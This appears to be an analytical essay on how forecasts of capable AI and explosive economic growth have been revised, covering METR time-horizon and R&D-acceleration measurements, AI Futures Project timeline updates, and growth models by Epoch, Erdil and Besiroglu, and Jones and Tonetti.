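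Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the faster doublings since early 2025, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by then.

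A bigger problem for economic forecasts is that most of METR's tasks are software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code by running the code, but they can't so easily reward it for choosing a good research direction. Much paid work is more like choosing a research direction than writing code, and nobody knows what length of software task corresponds to automating half of it.

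### The pace at Anthropic

The main published measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

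When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models' scores could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change in pace, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

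METR estimates an overall doubling for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers cannot fully check either estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

The range matters a good deal for a capability date. Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 would expect capable AI in ten years at the old pace. If the faster pace lasts and applies to everything the AI still has to learn, the wait falls to 7.7 years (mid-2034) at 1.3 times the old speed, 5 years (late 2031) at twice the speed, and 3.3 years (early 2030) at three times. The earliest and latest of these dates are about four years apart. Erdil and Tadepalli doubt that the faster pace applies to every skill.

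### Revisions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has explained its revisions in unusual detail. Its members, who include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, forecast when AI will automate coding and then AI research. None of these milestones depends on economic growth, so the revisions show how forecasters respond to evidence about AI, apart from any views about economics.

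In December 2025 a new model moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later. In the five-year comparison, the older model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The group divided the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| Slower expected growth in computing and staff | 1 year later |
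| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year later |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year later |

Measured AI progress accounted for about 0.6 of a year of the delay, because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected on a stricter test that requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time. Most of the rest came from corrections to the forecasting model, so the later date did not mean that AI had disappointed badly in 2025. The older model had overlooked that software improvements become harder to find, and a programming error had made it overstate how much early AI systems would help researchers.

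In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured AI progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent as more data came in.

The revisions in 2026 went the other way. Their medians for an Automated Coder, meaning AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers, were:

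| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements caused most of the April change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that decision alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. He was responding to evidence, but he revised his view of the requirement rather than a measurement.

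By August the group wanted a method that did not require guessing this threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because he combined this method with others.

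The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4. METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but warned that this was probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 4 gives an Automated Coder in autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives one in spring 2030.

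METR's report on Anthropic then caused a larger revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimates that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November. He had also given a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

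They support this with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Several depend on Anthropic's benchmark scores or its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so misleading evidence from Anthropic could make them all wrong together. The group published quickly because it considered the news urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

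### Earlier AI, but not necessarily more growth

An economist could accept all of these measurements without changing their estimate of the chance that capable AI leads to explosive growth. If that chance is one in three, Davidson's lower bound from 2021, then going from 80 percent confidence in capable AI by 2100 to certainty would raise the chance of explosive growth this century only from 27 to 33 percent.

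The same news about AI can greatly change a forecast of explosive growth by a near date such as 2040 and barely affect one for 2100. Suppose explosive growth has a one-in-three chance of following capable AI within five years, and otherwise never comes. If the chance of capable AI by 2035 rises from 20 to 70 percent, the chance of explosive growth by 2040 rises from 7 to 23 percent. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that explosive growth follows human-level AI barely changed while METR's measured time horizons were doubling every few months.

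Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction about AI research in *Updates from METR report*. He treats the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Better AI supplies more research labour, which leads to more research and then to better AI. Davidson now thinks improvements in AI increase research labour much more than he had believed. He changed his mind less about how much research the extra labour will produce, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still hold research back later.

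The findings bear on some economists' expectation that more research labour would achieve little without a matching increase in computation. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace of progress, driven mainly by labour, rules out the strongest version of that view. If he is right, measurements of AI can also change estimates of how likely explosive growth is to follow. But AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, so the absence of a severe bottleneck there is only weak evidence that there is none in construction, power grids or hospitals.

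An earlier capability date could also lengthen the lag. In Crox's run with both changes, the AI would arrive in 2028, when the world would have far fewer chips and robots than it has in 2040 in Davidson's original run. Better algorithms would let each chip do more, but someone would still have to build the robots, so bringing the capability date forward by eleven years might bring the growth date forward by much less.

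## How much changed economic assumptions moved the dates

Measurements of AI settle only part of a growth forecast, which also depends on how likely explosive growth is once capable AI exists, and how soon it would follow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' long-run forecasts for the American economy differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Even so, few forecasters have given an economic reason for changing a date.

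### What automating half of all work would add

People who doubt that explosive growth will follow usually point to bottlenecks, meaning tasks that AI can't do and that hold back everything else. A simple model shows how much these matter. Suppose the economy consists of many equally weighted tasks, AI makes a share f of them free, and the people who did them move to the rest. Let s be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with s below one. Output then rises to this multiple of its old level:

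(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − s))

This formula is rearranged from one in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), where f stands for the tasks that AI can't automate.

If AI takes over half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and produces twice as much. If the economy must combine tasks in fixed proportions (s = 0), output only doubles. At s = 0.5, the economy can also use some of AI's plentiful work in place of scarce human work, so output quadruples. The last column below shows how quickly automation has to happen for growth to average 30 percent a year.

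| Tasks automated | s | Rise in output | Growth per year if it takes ten years | Longest period that still gives 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 4 times | 14.9 percent | 5.3 years |
| 50 percent | 0.2 | 2.4 times | 9.1 percent | 3.3 years |
| 90 percent | 0.5 | 100 times | 58 percent | 17.6 years |
| 90 percent | 0.2 | 17.8 times | 33 percent | 11.0 years |

Explosive growth is therefore possible even with severe bottlenecks if AI takes over nine-tenths of all work within a decade, but much milder bottlenecks rule it out if AI takes over only half. Growth also rises over the decade. If AI automates 5 percent of tasks each year for ten years and s is 0.5, growth increases from 11 percent in the first year to 21 percent in the last.

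The model leaves out three important things. The first is capital. If buildings and equipment stay fixed and matter as much as they do in GATE, the fourfold rise shrinks to 2.5 times, or 9.4 percent a year. It also ignores new research, which would add to growth. And it treats automated work as free. If AI does the automated tasks m times as cheaply as people, the formula becomes:

[(1 − f) + f × m^−(1 − s)]^(−1/(1 − s))

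If half of all tasks are automated over ten years and the elasticity, s, is 0.5, growth averages 3.2 percent a year when AI costs half as much as people, 8.7 percent when it costs a tenth as much, and 12.7 percent when it costs a hundredth as much. The price of AI work therefore matters about as much as the elasticity.

The elasticity is hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but these describe how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them more tasks, so these estimates may overstate how easily one task can substitute for another.

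### Three more bottlenecks for GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model includes a version of this formula, and its default settings produced growth that even its authors found implausible. In June 2025 Potlogea and Ho reported what happened when they tried to slow it down with three optional additions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
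- People whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

The third sharply reduces growth in the simple model. It changes the exponent to −s/(1 − s), so automating half of all tasks at s = 0.5 doubles output instead of quadrupling it, and average annual growth over ten years falls from 14.9 to 7.2 percent.

With all three additions, GATE still gave 12 percent world growth when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation. Making tasks much harder to substitute for one another usually did not prevent this either. These results changed Potlogea and Ho's minds about bottlenecks, but they gave no date, and no probability from before or after the change.

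The GATE paper argues against adding more bottlenecks because the more a modeller adds to make the results look reasonable, the more the model reflects the answer the modeller wanted. GATE's three additions are off by default for the same reason. The worry is fair, but it also applies to a modeller who stops adding bottlenecks while growth is still explosive. None of the three additions accounts for the time it takes to build robots or for businesses to adopt AI, the delays GATE's critics mention most. Even with the additions, the model's planner spends about 15 percent of world output on AI at the start, so automation stays fast, and the speed of automation largely determines growth in the simple model.

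Erdil, who led the work on GATE, did not adopt its dates. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham quotes him as saying he did not personally predict that American growth would average 30 percent over the next ten years. His reasons were that his own timelines for such growth were longer and that the model might be wrong.

### Nine objections

Two years earlier, Erdil and Besiroglu had judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, assuming AI that can broadly replace human labour. They used "unlikely" to mean 10 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 10 percent.

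| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains are too large for restrictions to last worldwide |
| Land, energy or other fixed inputs run short | Unlikely | Output could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely | The slowest plausible case is 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unsafe or unreliable to use widely | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
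| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past GDP estimates show little bias |
| Research gets too difficult | Very unlikely | More digital workers could raise output anyway |
| People want other people to serve them | Very unlikely | This probably covers 5 to 10 percent of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

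On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu liken AI more to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, than to nuclear power. They also note that Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s.

The objections about fixed inputs and difficult research come down to one condition. Growth accelerates if

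β + λ/φ > 1

Here β measures how much output rises when society doubles everything that output can buy, such as machines and digital workers. The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu put this ratio at about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68, which means that doubling those inputs has to raise output by at least 60 percent. Economists usually assume that doubling all physical inputs raises output by 100 percent, which leaves a wide margin, but it may be impossible to buy more of some inputs. Based only on how often new bottlenecks have appeared in economic history, they would have given a 40 percent chance that one stops growth from rising tenfold.

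Even if that condition fails, growth could still be explosive for a while if digital workers are cheap enough. In a model without any technological progress, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent if a digital worker costs less than

$150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that such a worker would cost about that much on 2023 hardware if it needed as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If it needed ten times as much, it would cost $150,000, and explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices. Robots would add to the cost, and industrial robots at the time cost around $100,000 each.

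An earlier capability date could also mean a longer lag because computation would be more expensive at that point. If its price halves every 2.5 years, AI that arrives eight years earlier costs about ten times as much to run.

Erdil and Besiroglu found the objection that automation will be slow more convincing than most others, especially if general-purpose robots prove difficult. If automation took 80 years, output could grow 10,000-fold without explosive growth, because it would grow only 12 percent a year. They did not think it could take that long, and they expected growth to surge at the end even if automation proceeds at a steady pace, as it does in the simple model.

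Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They considered anything below 20 percent unreasonable. These numbers depend heavily on how the objections relate to one another. If all nine were independent and each had the middle probability in its range, the chance that none prevents explosive growth would be only 24 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu go higher because they think that if one objection fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Very capable AI would help people get around several bottlenecks at once, and several of the objections require a low elasticity of substitution. That is reasonable, but about half of their confidence comes from a correlation that nobody has measured.

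The paper's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen this century, while its conclusion gives about even odds of explosive growth if AGI arrives. Both estimates can be true only if the chance of AGI this century is at least 76 percent. The paper was revised at least twice, but the third version doesn't mention any change in confidence. Neither does the summary by Karger and colleagues, who date the paper to 2024 and report its odds as roughly 50 percent.

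### Weak links and feedback loops

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, is the most detailed recent case for slow growth. Jones and Tonetti, who call bottlenecks "weak links", first measured how much automation contributed to past American growth. Machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private businesses would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023.

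In the model, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI follows past patterns, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI automates the whole economy as fast as the computer industry has automated, incomes become infinite around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti's model differs from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula mostly in how much a newly automated task saves. In the formula, a task costs nothing once AI takes it over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker, so the savings come only later, as the machine improves. In the simple model with s = 0.5, if AI took over half of all tasks today at the same cost as people, then became 3 percent cheaper relative to them each year, output would be only 15 percent higher after ten years. If the cost of AI work instead halved every 2.5 years,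 output would be 2.6 times as high after ten years, or almost 10 percent growth a year.

Much therefore depends on whether AI resembles past machines in general or computers in particular. The history Jones and Tonetti use doesn't show which it resembles. That history is also less reliable than it looks, because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They describe the paper as preliminary.

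Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning in Jones's paper but not its dates. The paper's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040. The post forecasts at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones considers. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI, not only about economics.

Jones does not rule out explosive growth either. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the large gains will be delayed because people must automate the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up. For example, a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones as expecting AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly while adding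 only modestly to growth in the medium term. In a forecast, this argument lengthens the lag between advances in AI and explosive growth. It lowers the probability of explosive growth only if the forecast has a deadline, such as the 15-year limit in the Metaculus question.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. Automating research sets off two feedback loops. Better technology helps researchers invent better technology, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

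In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The six years start once AI has fully automated software research, so the figure is not a forecast of when growth will come. The authors describe the simulation as simple. Jones and Tonetti instead derive the pace of automation from history, so part of the gap between "within six years" and "around 2060" comes from different assumptions about what AI can already do at the start. In both models, growth explodes if automation goes far enough, and the speed of automation is decisive.

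Benjamin Jones (2025), of Northwestern University, finds that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of its tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Software and cancer treatment could therefore speed up by very different amounts. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. If they are right, the date when AI research is automated is a poor proxy for when growth will take off, and the date when capable robots arrive would be a better one.

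*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops would keep AI progress accelerating on its own: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for building more chips. These probabilities concern AI progress, and GDP could lag well behind it. Building more chips also depends most on factories, so the loop most likely to sustain acceleration may take the longest to start.

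### How quickly businesses take it up

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect look only about ten years ahead, and their estimates vary widely even when they use the same method. In Cunningham's collection of forecasts, Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into the same formula and got 0.68 points, about ten times as much.

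Acemoglu's calculation starts from estimates that AI could help with 20 percent of American tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With AI saving 27 percent of the labour cost on each, the total gain is at most 0.71 percent over the decade. If AI did the same tasks at no cost, the formula with s at 0.5 would give almost 10 percent. Acemoglu's low figure therefore doesn't show that growth can't accelerate, because it depends on assumptions about how many tasks AI will do and how much it will save, and better AI would change both.

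Cunningham lists an estimated gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points from economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2024, and one of 0.4 to 1.3 points from a similar team in 2025. The apparent doubling within six months is partly due to a change of measure. The first range is for total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital can't explain, and the second is for output per worker. The 2024 range for output per worker was 0.4 to 0.9, so only the top had risen. The later study also covered more countries and used different scenarios.

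Earlier technologies suggest that a productivity boom from AI could take a long time to arrive. Economists at Goldman Sachs found that such booms tend to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it. In early 2024, fewer than 5 percent of American firms used AI, according to OECD economists, though its use has spread since.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, gives one of the few explicit estimates of the adoption lag in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will take less than three years to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them, and a 50 percent chance that it will take less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than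 computer companies' did at the same stage. AI could also install itself, which computers could not. Almost all of the probability Alexander puts on a lag of more than ten years comes from regulation.

Alexander's most likely scenario has such AI arriving in 2031 and GDP going "vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. This lag of roughly five to ten years is in the same range as Erdil's.

Output data so far show little effect from AI. In the simple model, making 1 percent of all tasks free in a year would raise output by 1.3 percent at s = 0.2 and by 2 percent at s = 0.5. World growth is still near 3 percent, so AI has probably not yet automated even 1 percent of the world's work in a year at negligible cost, unless something else slowed growth by as much.

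Revenue supports the same conclusion for 2025, but less clearly for the next few years. One percent of the world's wages is about $500 billion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue of $30.5 billion a year, about a sixteenth of that. But if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass $500 billion during 2027. AI may also be worth more to customers than they pay for it.

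The evidence on employment is mixed. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but the fall was not closely linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Other researchers found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

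Forecasters cannot use this evidence to estimate how long the lag will be once AI can do most work. Weak growth in 2025 is equally consistent with a long lag and with AI that still could not do most jobs. Forecasters could distinguish the two explanations only if AI could clearly do a large share of paid work and output still did not respond.

By contrast, the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the American economy to grow only 3.5 percent a year even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Twenty years of growth at that rate instead of 2 percent would leave output 34 percent higher. By the formula, automating 14 to 21 percent of tasks for free would add as much. The economists must expect AI to do far less of the work than it could, to save little on the work it does, or to run into bottlenecks much worse than s = 0.2.

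### Whose dates moved for economic reasons

Few of the forecasters who have published more than one date or estimate name an economic reason for the change.

| Forecaster | Economic assumption that changed | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett, 2022 | Regulation would delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of about 20 | 10 to 17 years earlier |
| Cotra, 2022 | Profitable AI would attract more research spending | Part of a ten-year move, size not stated |
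| Potlogea and Ho, 2025 | Bottlenecks restrain growth less than expected | No date given |
| Erdil, 2023 to 2025 | None documented | Earlier, mainly because of AI revenue and progress |
| Davidson, 2021 to 2026 | None documented for growth | No new growth date or probability |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | None documented | See below |
| Alexander | None | Says his views have not changed since AI 2027 |

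Barnett's revision is the only clear case of an economic or political judgement moving a growth date by a stated amount. No new evidence about AI prompted the revision, but it was similar in size to the change from Crox's new inputs, which made the date in Davidson's model eleven years earlier.

Jones and Tonetti may not have revised their date for a growth explosion, even though two drafts of their paper give different ones. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier draft, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The version from the end of March 2026 has an explosion around 2060, but only in the scenario based on the computer industry. The earlier numbers may come from the scenario based on past patterns.
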